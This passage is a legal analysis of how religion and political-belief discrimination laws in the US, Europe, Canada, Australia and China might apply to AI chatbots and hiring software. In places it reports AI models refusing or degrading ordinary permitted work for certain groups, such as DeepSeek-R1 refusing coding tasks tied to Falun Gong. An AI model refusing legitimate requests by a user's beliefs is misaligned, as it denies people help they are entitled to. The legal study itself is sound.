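Seattle protects "political ideology", which its code defines as any idea or belief about the "purpose, conduct, organization, function or basis of government", whether or not a political party holds it. The definition also covers related conduct that does not cause "substantial and material disruption" of a business's property rights. The city first added political ideology to its housing law in 1975, according to *A Look at Seattle's "Other" Protected Classes*, a 2003 article by Bronstein and Larrainzar of the city's civil rights staff. The Seattle Office for Civil Rights' *Seattle Enforcement Categories* now lists it as protected in public places, jobs, housing and contracting.

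The Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 126649* (2022) extended the city's discrimination laws to cover pregnancy outcomes and kept politics on the list of protected traits. It defines discrimination in public accommodations as conduct whose effect is to "adversely affect or differentiate between" people because of a listed trait. Refusing a request from one group of users while answering it for another would easily fit that wording. Giving liberals and conservatives different answers might also fit, because it differentiates between them even if neither is worse off. However, the Seattle Office for Civil Rights tells the public that discrimination is illegal when the treatment harms someone, and a user who gets the answer he hoped for would struggle to show harm.

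Claimants have often lost on the facts. Two customers complained that businesses had mistreated them for wearing "Make America Great Again" hats. The office accepted neither claim because it found that the businesses had reacted to the customers' belligerent behaviour.

A 2021 decision raises a more serious doubt about the rule. An insurance agency had fired an employee after customers learned that she belonged to a white nationalist group. The office found the firing lawful, partly because she might discriminate against clients and partly because some clients had already left in protest. Volokh objects that a business could then cite public anger whenever a belief was unpopular enough, which would leave the people most likely to need the protection without it. The decision concerned a job and sets no precedent, but if the office applied the same reasoning to customers, an AI company could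 defend a model that refused members of an extremist group by citing the backlash it would otherwise face.

### The dispute over California

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all business establishments. Its list of protected traits includes religion, citizenship and primary language, but not politics. The California Supreme Court nevertheless wrote in *In re Cox* (1970) that a shopping centre could not exclude people for having long hair, being Black, or belonging to the John Birch Society (a far-right group) or the American Civil Liberties Union. In *Marina Point v. Wolfson* (1982), a case about a landlord who refused to rent to families with children, the court said the act bars "arbitrary discrimination" and gave political affiliation as an example.

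Neither case depended on anyone's politics, so the remarks are dicta, comments that a court did not need to make to decide the case and that do not bind later courts. They have still had some influence. A federal appeals court treated the *Cox* wording as good law in 1990, and Volokh cites a 1988 newspaper report about four people who won a civil rights case after a café ejected them for wearing Nazi pins.

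Federal trial courts have read the act the other way. In *Williams v. City of Bakersfield* (2015), a judge wrote that it "does not protect against discrimination based upon political affiliation". Another judge took the same view in *Kenney v. City of San Diego* (2013). Volokh observes that neither decision discussed *Marina Point*. Both are weak authority, because federal trial courts do not settle questions of state law, and the plaintiff in *Kenney* had conceded the point.

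A later California Supreme Court decision gives the narrow reading better support. *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) allowed a landlord to require a minimum income, and limited the act to the listed traits and similar personal characteristics. But the court counted personal beliefs among those characteristics, so the act could still cover political beliefs. A company with users in California could not safely assume that a claim of political discrimination would fail.

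### Hard cases

Some users hold beliefs that are neither clearly religious nor clearly political. An ethical vegan might organise her life around a moral philosophy without believing in any god. The federal employment regulation *"Religious" nature of a practice or belief* (eCFR) treats moral or ethical beliefs as religious if a person sincerely holds them "with the strength of traditional religious views". The standard comes from two Supreme Court cases, from 1965 and 1970, about men who objected to military service.

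The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, explains the limits in its manual on religious discrimination, *Section 12* (2021). Courts look for beliefs about ultimate questions such as life, purpose and death, and for a system of belief rather than one isolated teaching. Strong feeling is not enough to make a belief religious. In one of the manual's examples, an employee with a tattoo of her favourite band's logo says the band is essentially her religion, and the EEOC treats this as a personal preference. The EEOC also excludes social, political and economic philosophies. The vegan might therefore qualify if her diet followed from a comprehensive ethical system, but a libertarian who cared just as deeply about low taxes probably would not.

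The manual does not bind courts, and it concerns employment, so a court deciding a case about a restaurant or a chatbot might protect different beliefs. D.C. makes the vegan's argument easier outside employment, because its Office of Human Rights defines religion to include the equivalent "in secular faiths" and the absence of any faith. Title VII also protects people with no religion.

A one-line cue about a user's identity seldom reveals which kind of belief the user holds. The EEOC points out that a claim over a dismissal depends on the motivation of the person who discriminated, not on the employee's actual beliefs. An employer that rejected an applicant because it thought she was Hindu could not avoid liability by showing that she was a vegan and not a Hindu.

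Opposition to abortion can be religious, political or both. Under the EEOC's approach, a political view is still protected if it is part of a comprehensive religious belief system. Two job applicants could write the same sentence against abortion, one as a Catholic following her church's teaching and the other as a conservative making a secular argument about rights, and Title VII would clearly protect only the Catholic. If a screening model scored both of them lower for that sentence, she would still have trouble proving religious discrimination, because the employer would reply that the lower score was due to her opinion and not her faith. In Seattle, both applicants could also claim discrimination based on political ideology. In D.C., the conservative would need to have endorsed a party to claim political discrimination.

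American authorities have treated Falun Gong, the movement whose name led DeepSeek-R1 to refuse many coding tasks, as a religion. In 2008, a restaurant in Flushing, New York, ejected ten customers, including an eight-year-old girl, on three occasions because people in their parties wore shirts showing Falun Gong's tenets. The Justice Department sued under Title II. In a 2010 *Consent Judgment* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, the owners admitted liability and agreed not to discriminate by religion, religious dress or "association with Falun Gong". They also had to pay for four paired tests over four years, an in-person version of the paired-prompt test.

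Because the restaurant settled, no judge had to decide whether Falun Gong is a religion. Another federal court in New York decided that question in a lawsuit over attacks on practitioners' street tables in Flushing. The defendants denied that Falun Gong was a religion, but according to HRLF's *Current Cases*, an account sympathetic to the plaintiffs, the court held that American constitutional tradition "mandates a finding that Falun Gong is a religion". If a model refused a Falun Gong practitioner, the practitioner would probably have little difficulty proving that Falun Gong is a religion. A claim under Title II would also require showing that the law covers the AI service.

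For some groups, religion overlaps with ethnicity, so claimants can also claim racial discrimination. In 2025 the Justice Department sued a coffee house in Oakland, California, alleging in its *Complaint* that the business discriminated against Jewish customers by both race and religion. The department's *United States v. Fathi Abdulrahim Harara et al. (N.D. Cal.)* page describes at least three alleged incidents in four months. The owners argued that these were too isolated and too different to form a pattern, but in September 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The coffee house closed indefinitely before its trial date of 26 October 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *Oakland coffee shop that ousted Jewish patrons suspends operations amid antisemitism lawsuits* (2026).

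Section 1981, a federal law from 1866, gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens have, and it applies to private businesses. It does not mention religion, but in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court held that discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics counts as racial discrimination under the statute. An Iraqi-born Muslim professor could therefore sue over a denial of tenure if he proved that the college had discriminated against him for being an Arab, and not solely for his religion. On the same day, in *Shaare Tefila Congregation v. Cobb*, the court allowed Jews to sue under the companion statute on property after vandals painted antisemitic slogans on a synagogue.

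A customer who got worse service from a paid AI product for being Jewish or Arab might have a claim under section 1981, but a customer who got worse service for being Methodist would not. The law is less clear for a convert to Judaism, who has the religion but not the ancestry. CrowdStrike's DeepSeek test named both Uyghurs and Falun Gong practitioners. Section 1981 could apply to Uyghurs, but Falun Gong practitioners would have to rely on laws that list religion.

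The table gives the main protections for each trait.

| Trait | Law | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Title II, Civil Rights Act | Hotels, restaurants, entertainment |
| Religion | Title VII, Civil Rights Act | Employment |
| Religion | Fair Housing Act | Housing |
| Religion | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit |
| Race, including ancestry and ethnicity | Section 1981 | Contracts |
| Party membership or endorsement | D.C. Human Rights Act | Public accommodations, employment, housing, education |
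| Involvement with political groups | Miami Beach ordinance | Public accommodations, housing |
| Political affiliation, undefined | Virgin Islands, Shreveport and Wayne County laws | Public accommodations, housing |
| Political affiliation, disputed | California's Unruh Act | Business establishments, including landlords |
| Political ideas | Puerto Rico statutes | Public accommodations, property |
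| Political ideas, uncertain | Montana constitution | Public accommodations |
| Political opinion | Harford, Howard and Prince George's County ordinances (Maryland) | Public accommodations, housing |
| Political ideology and related conduct | Seattle code | Public accommodations, employment, housing, contracting |
| Political opinions | South Carolina statute | Housing, employment |

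## Which beliefs other countries protect

Legislators outside the United States have also protected religion more readily than politics, and employees more readily than customers. An AI company that sells the same chatbot across Europe faces different rules in each country. If it knowingly refused to serve conservatives, for example, it could be committing a crime in France but breaking no equality statute in Germany.

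### European Union law

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including religion and "political or any other opinion". By its terms, the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has let individuals use Article 21 against private organisations, but only in fields that EU law covers. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman with no religious affiliation could rely on it against a Protestant organisation that had rejected her for a job, because an EU directive covered religious discrimination in employment. No EU equality directive covers discrimination against customers for their political opinions.

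The directive in that case was the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which requires member states to ban discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation in employment and occupation, including selection criteria, promotion, pay and dismissal. It would apply if an employer ranked applicants with a model that marked down those who mentioned a mosque. It also covers access to vocational guidance, so it might apply to a careers chatbot. It does not cover the sale of services in general.

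In *LF v SCRL* (2022), a case about a headscarf at a Belgian housing company, the Court of Justice held that "belief" in the directive covers religious, philosophical and spiritual beliefs but not political ones. Member states may give more protection than the directive requires, and some have.

A separate EU directive from 2000 prohibits discrimination in services based on race or ethnic origin. A Jewish customer who got worse service might therefore have a claim of ethnic discrimination that a Catholic customer would lack, much as under section 1981 in the United States.

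In July 2008 the European Commission proposed to extend the protection for religion or belief to healthcare, education, housing and other goods and services. The proposal needs the agreement of every member state. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), a progress report, describes more than 17 years of talks in which a very large majority of member states supported the proposal. The other states worried about cost, legal uncertainty and the loss of national powers over matters such as education.

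The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but later reversed that decision. In a letter to ministers, it cited the support of the European Parliament and most member states, and said it had made the proposal a priority for 2026. Three governments still had general reservations in November 2025. Agence Europe's *Italy, Germany and Czech Republic still reject adoption of ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* had named them that June. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, listed an agreement among its aims, "Member States permitting", according to Agence Europe.

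If adopted, the proposal would greatly help a religious user whom a chatbot refused, but it would not help a conservative or a socialist refused for their politics. It covers the same four grounds as the employment directive, and political belief is not one of them.

### France, the Netherlands and Germany

France treats discrimination by private businesses as a crime. Article 225-1 of its Penal Code, reproduced in OPPBTP's *Article 225-1 du Code pénal* (2022), lists more than twenty grounds, including political opinions and religion. Article 225-2 makes it an offence to refuse someone a good or service on one of these grounds, or to attach a condition based on one. According to OPPBTP's *Article 225-2 du Code pénal* (2022), the maximum penalty for an individual is three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. It rises to five years and €75,000 if the refusal happens in a place open to the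 public, which describes a restaurant more clearly than a chatbot.

Article 225-1 of the French Penal Code prohibits discrimination based on a person's membership of a religion, "vraie ou supposée" (real or supposed), so it would still protect a user whom an AI system wrongly identified as Muslim. Those words do not apply to political opinions, and French courts must read criminal statutes strictly, so a user wrongly identified as a socialist would have a weaker case.

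The article also protects organisations from worse treatment because of their members' religion or politics. This would help a church or party whose software contractor named the organisation in a system prompt, as in CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek.

Two limits make a conviction over a chatbot unlikely. Article 225-2 punishes refusals and discriminatory conditions, so it fits a chatbot that refuses some users much better than one that gives them poor answers or tailors answers to their politics. The discrimination must also be intentional, according to Service-Public's *What is discrimination?* (2024), a French government guide. A developer whose model had accidentally learned to refuse conservatives would lack that intent. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the company had seen this pattern in test results and released the model anyway. A French civil statute, Law 2008-496, also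 lists political opinions as a protected ground, covers services and does not require proof of a crime.

The Dutch *General Equal Treatment Act* is simpler and goes further. Article 1 lists political opinion alongside religion and belief, according to Legislationline's unofficial translation. Article 7 applies the ban on discrimination to anyone who offers goods or services in the course of a business, and separately mentions advice about school or career choices. A summary on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, gives shops, restaurants and sports clubs as examples.

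Article 1 also defines direct discrimination differently from the EU directive. The directive requires that someone was treated "less favourably" than another person. The Dutch text, as amended in the Staatsblad (2011), the official gazette, requires only that the person was treated "op een andere wijze", in a different way. Under that wording, a model that gave liberals and conservatives different answers about abortion could discriminate against both. But Article 10, on proof, refers to a distinction made to the person's disadvantage, so a claimant who liked the answer he got would probably fail on that point, as he might in Seattle.

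Germany protects customers much less. The purpose clause of its equality act, the AGG, covers "religion or belief", and the act protects both in employment. Section 19, on contracts with customers, covers religion but not belief or politics, as translated in Gesetze im Internet's *General Act on Equal Treatment* (2006). If a chatbot refused to serve people because of their beliefs, a German Muslim could therefore complain but a humanist could not, even though the act would protect her humanism at work.

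Section 19 also covers only some contracts. It applies to private insurance and to "bulk business", meaning deals that a company typically makes in large numbers on similar terms, regardless of who the customer is. A standard chatbot subscription fits that description. A company can still defend treating customers differently by religion if it had objective grounds, such as avoiding threats or preventing damage. A developer would probably cite this exception to defend a safety filter, and would then have to explain why safety required treating users differently by religion.

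In the leading German dispute over a customer's politics, a spa hotel in Brandenburg barred Udo Voigt, then leader of the far-right NPD. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice held that the AGG did not protect his political convictions. It upheld the ban for future visits but not for a stay the hotel had already confirmed, because the hotel had no sufficient reason to break that contract. If a chatbot refused a paying user because of his politics, he might make the same argument based on his subscription contract.

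A government bill from June 2026 would leave this gap open because it adds neither belief nor political opinion to section 19. The bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), would strengthen protection against sex discrimination in contracts, set up a free conciliation service and give claimants four months instead of two to assert a claim. It was still before parliament on 24 June, when the Bundestag published the upper house's comments and the government's reply.

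### Great Britain and the *Grainger* test

Section 10 of the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, protects religion, "religious or philosophical belief", and the lack of either, but the act does not list political belief separately. Section 29 applies this protection to services offered to the public, whether or not the customer pays, so it could cover a free chatbot. The act counts poorer quality as a failure to provide the service, so it covers worse answers as well as refusals.

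Politics can come in through the word "philosophical". In *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), a property company had made its head of sustainability redundant, and he said the reason was his belief in man-made climate change and the duty to act on it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify, and set out five conditions:

1. The person must genuinely hold the belief.
2. It must be a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of the evidence.
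3. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It must reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and not in conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

The judge thought that supporting a political party might not meet this test, but that belief in a political philosophy such as socialism, Marxism or free-market capitalism might. The rule in Washington, D.C., is nearly the opposite, protecting party membership but not general political beliefs.

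Employment tribunals have since accepted left-wing democratic socialism and a Scottish National Party councillor's belief in Scottish independence as protected beliefs, though the claimant in the socialism case eventually lost for other reasons. Each ruling depended on how the claimant described and lived by the belief, and first-instance rulings do not bind other tribunals. A court hearing a claim about a chatbot would therefore have to decide afresh whether the belief is protected.

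The fifth condition excludes fewer beliefs than its wording suggests. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), the appeal tribunal held that a belief fails the condition only if it is akin to Nazism or totalitarianism, or amounts to destroying other people's rights, so the claimant's belief that sex is immutable met the condition, though many people find it offensive. In 2024 the same tribunal upheld a decision against an English nationalist whose views included hostility to Muslims.

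The test suits an employee who can explain her convictions at length in court better than it suits a chatbot user. The POLI-SHIFT biographies called a user "conservative" without saying what he believed. A real user with a worked-out conservative philosophy might satisfy *Grainger*, but one who only votes Conservative, or who wants lower immigration because of last year's figures, probably would not. The model would have reacted to the same word in each case. A British claim about political refusals therefore depends heavily on finding a claimant whose beliefs meet the test.

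### Northern Ireland and the European Convention

Northern Ireland avoids this difficulty because its Fair Employment and Treatment Order 1998 protects political opinion as well as religious belief. The Order covers services as well as employment, which is why the customer in *Ashers* could plead political discrimination. It also covers a person's supposed belief or opinion, and the absence of one. If a model inferred from a user's street or school that he was a unionist (someone who wants Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom) and treated him worse, he could bring a claim even if the inference was wrong.

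The Order does not protect opinions that approve of violence for political ends connected with Northern Irish affairs. A developer could therefore let its model refuse a user who endorsed a paramilitary campaign, but not one who only shared the campaign's constitutional aim. A crude safety filter could easily treat both users the same way.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which 46 countries have joined, lists "political or other opinion" as a protected ground in Article 14. However, Article 14 forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as freedom of religion or expression, and the Convention does not include a right to buy software. Protocol 12 contains a broader ban. The Netherlands has ratified it, but the United Kingdom, France and Germany have not.

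People also bring Convention claims against states, not companies, so a ruling affects a company only if the state then changes its law. In *Redfearn v United Kingdom* (2012), a contractor had dismissed a bus driver in Bradford after he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party. He had not worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal, and British discrimination law did not cover his party membership. The European Court of Human Rights held that the United Kingdom had breached his freedom of association by leaving him without a remedy. In 2013 Parliament removed the minimum period of service for people dismissed over their political opinions or affiliation. That change helped employees, but a customer in Britain who claims discrimination over a political belief must still satisfy *Grainger*.

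### Quebec and Australia

Section 10 of Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms lists both religion and "political convictions" as prohibited grounds of discrimination. Section 12 forbids refusing, on any of those grounds, to contract for goods or services ordinarily offered to the public. Several other provinces, including Manitoba and Nova Scotia, also protect political belief or activity in some form, but the federal Canadian Human Rights Act and Ontario's Human Rights Code do not. A company that offers the same chatbot across Canada would face a greater risk of liability for refusing users over their politics in Montreal than in Toronto.

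In Australia, protection depends on the state and on whether the person is an employee or a customer. The federal Fair Work Act 2009 forbids employers to act against staff or applicants because of religion or political opinion, subject to exceptions. No federal statute gives customers equivalent protection. Victoria and Queensland have laws that cover "political belief or activity" and "religious belief or activity" in services as well as work. The New South Wales Anti-Discrimination Act 1977 does not list politics, and covers discrimination against religious people mainly where they belong to an "ethno-religious" group. If a chatbot refused to serve a customer for being a Baptist, the customer would have much less legal protection in Sydney than in Melbourne.

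### China's measures on generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 contains the duty to uphold core socialist values and the content bans described earlier. Its next paragraph requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health when they choose training data, design algorithms, train models and run the service. Few laws elsewhere apply a ban on belief discrimination so directly to how a model is made.

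A provider can often comply with both paragraphs. It can train its model to refuse a forbidden slogan no matter who asks, and to help a Buddhist and an atheist equally with their tax returns. Complying with both is harder when the state regards the belief itself as a threat. A model that refused to help Falun Gong practitioners would seem to discriminate by belief, yet a provider might see helping them as a breach of the content rules. The Chinese government classes Falun Gong as an "evil cult", so it is unlikely to fault a provider for refusing to help them. China's constitution protects only "normal" religious activities, which leaves the state to decide what is normal.

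TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, shows how officials expect providers to balance the duties. A provider must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, beliefs and ethnic groups. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit discourages providers from making models that refuse every sensitive topic. But the test doesn't vary the user, so a model could pass it while refusing Muslims more often than atheists.

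Users who think a service breaks the measures can complain to the authorities. The government that wrote both the ban on discrimination and the content rules therefore decides which one prevails, so a user is unlikely to challenge the content rules successfully under the ban.

### Religious and political data

European data protection law protects political opinions, though most European equality laws do not. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveal "political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs" and several other traits, unless an exception applies. The rule covers both services and employment in every EU country. The United Kingdom kept an equivalent rule after leaving the EU.

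A company breaches Article 9 of the GDPR if it handles data about a user's religion or political opinions without a legal ground, so the user does not have to show that anyone else got a better answer. But Article 9 does not guarantee equal answers. A company with valid permission to record that a user is Catholic would comply with it even if the company's model then gave her worse answers, though she could argue that this breached the GDPR's separate duty to process data fairly.

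A user can reveal a belief in a chat without stating it. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption body had to publish officials' declarations, which could include the name of a partner. The Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR applied because the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's tracking of its users on other websites, the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

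These rulings create a problem for companies that run chatbots. Timoneda found that six AI systems could infer users' political leanings after they had stated a view on one issue. Under *Meta*, a company can't defend itself by saying it never wanted to know its users' politics. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban, and months of chat logs would often contain such an item.

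It is less certain that Article 9 applies every time a model reads a passing remark. Suppose a user asks for a recipe for a meal after Friday prayers, the model suggests a lamb stew, and the company keeps nothing. On a literal reading, the company has processed data revealing religion. A regulator would have a much stronger case if the system had written "user is Muslim" into a memory that shaped later answers. Entries containing special-category data seem to be common, judging by the donated ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied.

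The most useful exception for a chatbot company is explicit consent. A user who asks the system to remember that she keeps kosher has probably given it, but a user who only mentions it while asking about a restaurant has not obviously agreed to a permanent record. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", which might include a politician's party but is unlikely to include a private conversation.

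Article 22 adds a rule for decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The company may not base these decisions on special-category data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The rule could cover the automatic rejection of a job or loan application, but it would not cover a chatbot's refusal to write a poem.

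The EU's AI Act names the same traits, but its ban on inferring them is narrow. Article 5 prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer an individual's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, race or sexual orientation. The ban could cover a voice assistant that guessed a caller's religion from his accent, but it would not cover a text chatbot that guessed it from his words, because they are not biometric data.

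The act's other main provision on these traits, Article 10, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This conflicts with the GDPR, because a company that avoids recording religion cannot easily check how its system treats religious people. As enacted in 2024, Article 10 let these developers process special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. Paired-prompt tests use invented users, so a developer that could run them would find it harder to justify collecting data on real people's beliefs.

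In 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would also have extended the permission for bias testing to deployers and to other kinds of AI system. A company that wants to test a general chatbot on real users' religious data would have to check how much of that extension the final text kept.

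### The laws compared

| Law | Religion | Politics | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2000/78 | Yes | No | Employment |
| French Penal Code | Yes | Yes | Employment and services, if intentional |
| Dutch General Equal Treatment Act | Yes | Yes | Employment and services |
| German AGG | Yes | No | Employment, mass-market contracts and private insurance |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Yes | Only as a philosophical belief | Employment and services |
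| 1998 Order (Northern Ireland) | Yes | Yes, except support for political violence | Employment and services |
| European Convention, Article 14 | Yes | Yes | Claims against states, within other Convention rights |
| Quebec Charter | Yes | Yes | Employment and services |
| Fair Work Act (Australia) | Yes | Yes | Employment |
| Victoria and Queensland statutes | Yes | Yes | Employment and services |
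| New South Wales statute | Mainly ethno-religious groups | No | Employment and services |
| China's interim measures | "Belief" | Not named | Public generative AI services |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Yes | Yes | Processing of personal data |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Yes | Inference from biometric data |

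## Which services and companies are covered, and what they can be made to pay

A law that protects a user's belief gives the user a claim only if it also covers the company and its service. Many anti-discrimination statutes were written when customers visited businesses in person, and some define the businesses they cover by listing kinds of premises. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside a law that would apply to a hotel or a restaurant.

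### Title II and physical places

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies only to a "place of public accommodation". Its closed list of these places covers lodging, places that sell food to eat on the premises, petrol stations, cinemas, theatres, stadiums and any "other place of exhibition or entertainment". It also covers establishments located inside one of these or containing one. A chatbot company could plausibly fall only under "entertainment".

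Saad Noah, a Muslim subscriber to the internet provider AOL, made that argument about two of its chat rooms, "Beliefs Islam" and "Koran". Between 1998 and 2000, other members posted insults and threats against Muslims in these rooms. Noah reported dozens of the messages, then emailed AOL's chief executive. He alleged that AOL did nothing, although it did not tolerate such abuse in rooms about other faiths. He also alleged that AOL had issued false warnings to Muslims and briefly closed his account. He cancelled his subscription and in 2002 sued without a lawyer.

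In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner, Inc.* (2003), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed the case, holding that Section 230, the federal immunity for online platforms, barred the Title II claim. It also held that the claim would have failed anyway because a chat room is not a physical place. Every business named in the statute occupies a physical structure, so the judge concluded that "other place of exhibition or entertainment" must mean one too. The Supreme Court had read that phrase broadly in 1969, but it was applying it to an amusement park, which is a physical place. Two appeals courts had since refused to apply Title II to the Boy Scouts and to a group that informed the public about cults, because neither was tied to a particular facility.

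Noah also relied on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which some courts have applied to businesses that customers never visit. The ADA's list includes a "travel service" and an "insurance office", whose customers might only write or phone. Title II has no such terms, so Justia Verdict's *Another Strike Against § 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2020) suggests that Title II may be narrower.

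*Noah* is a trial court decision and does not bind other courts, but its reading follows the statute's wording closely, and later claimants have also lost. *Muslim Loses Case Against Facebook Over Discriminatory Content Moderation*, by the law professor Goldman, describes another Muslim user's claim that failed on the same two grounds. *Free Speech for Me but Not for Airbnb* (2024), a law review note, criticises "narrow, formalistic interpretations" that let digital companies avoid their duty to serve people equally. This criticism is a good reason for Congress to amend Title II, but a user suing today would probably lose.

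Title II might still apply when a covered business uses a model. The *Noah* court required a place of public accommodation to be a physical facility or have a clear connection to one. If a hotel's booking assistant turned away a guest who mentioned his mosque, he could sue the hotel because the refusal would keep him out of a physical facility. He would have no such connection to rely on if ChatGPT refused to plan the same trip.

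### How Washington, D.C., extended its law to online services

In 2018 the conservative legal group Freedom Watch and the right-wing activist Laura Loomer sued Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple. They alleged that the companies had conspired to suppress conservative views, that this had reduced Freedom Watch's audience and revenue, and that Facebook and Twitter had barred Loomer. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2019), the plaintiffs also alleged, under the D.C. Human Rights Act, that the companies gave better service to people they did not perceive as Republican or Jewish.

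In *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2020), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the trial court's dismissal of the case. The free speech claim failed because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The conspiracy claim failed because similar conduct by several companies does not show that they agreed on it.

The discrimination claim failed because D.C.'s highest local court had held in 1981 that a public accommodation must operate from a "particular place", and Freedom Watch had alleged only that the companies did business in the city. The D.C. government supported Freedom Watch on this point, arguing that the 1981 ruling was only preliminary and that the city's human rights commission had since rejected the requirement. The judges said this might be right, but saw no reason to think the local court would change its mind. They did not decide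 whether the companies had treated Republicans or Jews worse.

The D.C. Council then changed the statute, and its current text covers any person or place that provides a service to someone in the District, "whether or not" it has a physical location there or charges for the service. A free chatbot used by someone in the District easily fits this definition. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law writes in *Washington, D.C. Passes Landmark Civil Rights Legislation* that D.C. was the sixth jurisdiction to apply its public accommodations law to online commerce and the first to do so by legislation.

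A D.C. Superior Court judge later applied the new definition to an algorithm in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). A civil rights nonprofit alleged that Meta steered for-profit college advertisements towards Black users and public university advertisements towards white users. The judge refused to dismiss the case, accepting that delivering personalised advertisements could be a service and that Meta could have denied Black users equal enjoyment of it.

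The ruling concerned race, and the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. It still helps a chatbot user, because a chatbot's answers are more obviously a service than the advertisements in a user's feed.

### Laws that cover businesses of every kind

California's Unruh Act covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". The California Supreme Court applied it to an online company in *White v. Square* (2019). Square processes card payments, and its terms of service excluded bankruptcy lawyers. A bankruptcy lawyer visited the website intending to sign up, read the terms and left. The court held that he could sue without opening an account.

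In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court allowed an Unruh claim to proceed alleging that Facebook's advertising tools had kept insurance ads from women and older people. The two decisions make it very likely that the act covers a commercial chatbot offered to Californians. But a claimant must usually prove intentional discrimination, and the act does not cover employment, which has its own California statute.

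Justia summarises other states' definitions, which vary. Kansas covers anyone who offers goods or services to the public, and Arkansas and Delaware have similar wording. Florida's list of places resembles Title II's. Arizona's law bans discrimination in the quality of a service as well as refusals to serve, so it would fit a complaint that a chatbot gave some users worse answers, if a court accepted that the law covered chatbots.

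Iowa's law covers services offered for a fee, but it covers free services only if they have government support, so it might cover a company's paid chatbot but not the free version. Courts in states with broadly worded laws could still require physical premises, as the federal courts did when they applied D.C.'s old law.

### Screening applicants, tenants and borrowers

Employment, housing and credit laws regulate decisions, wherever a company makes them. An employer can therefore be liable for using a model to reject applicants, even if the same model falls outside Title II when used as a chatbot. It is harder to say whether the software company is also liable.

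*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on that question. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. His claims rest on Title VII, section 1981, federal age and disability discrimination law, and California law, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

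Workday replied that it only supplied software. Mobley first argued that Workday was an "employment agency", which federal law covers by name. The court rejected this in 2024 because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for employers. But federal law also covers an employer's agents, and the court accepted that Workday could be one. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday's customers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

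In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that its tools might work differently for each employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court found a common policy in the use of Workday's recommendation system and a common injury in being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". Workday can still present evidence against treating the applicants as a group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers.

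The court ruled in June 2026 that Workday must also face the claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday had argued that it could not be liable under the state's employment statute unless the employer using its software was also liable. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the court disagreed, holding that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

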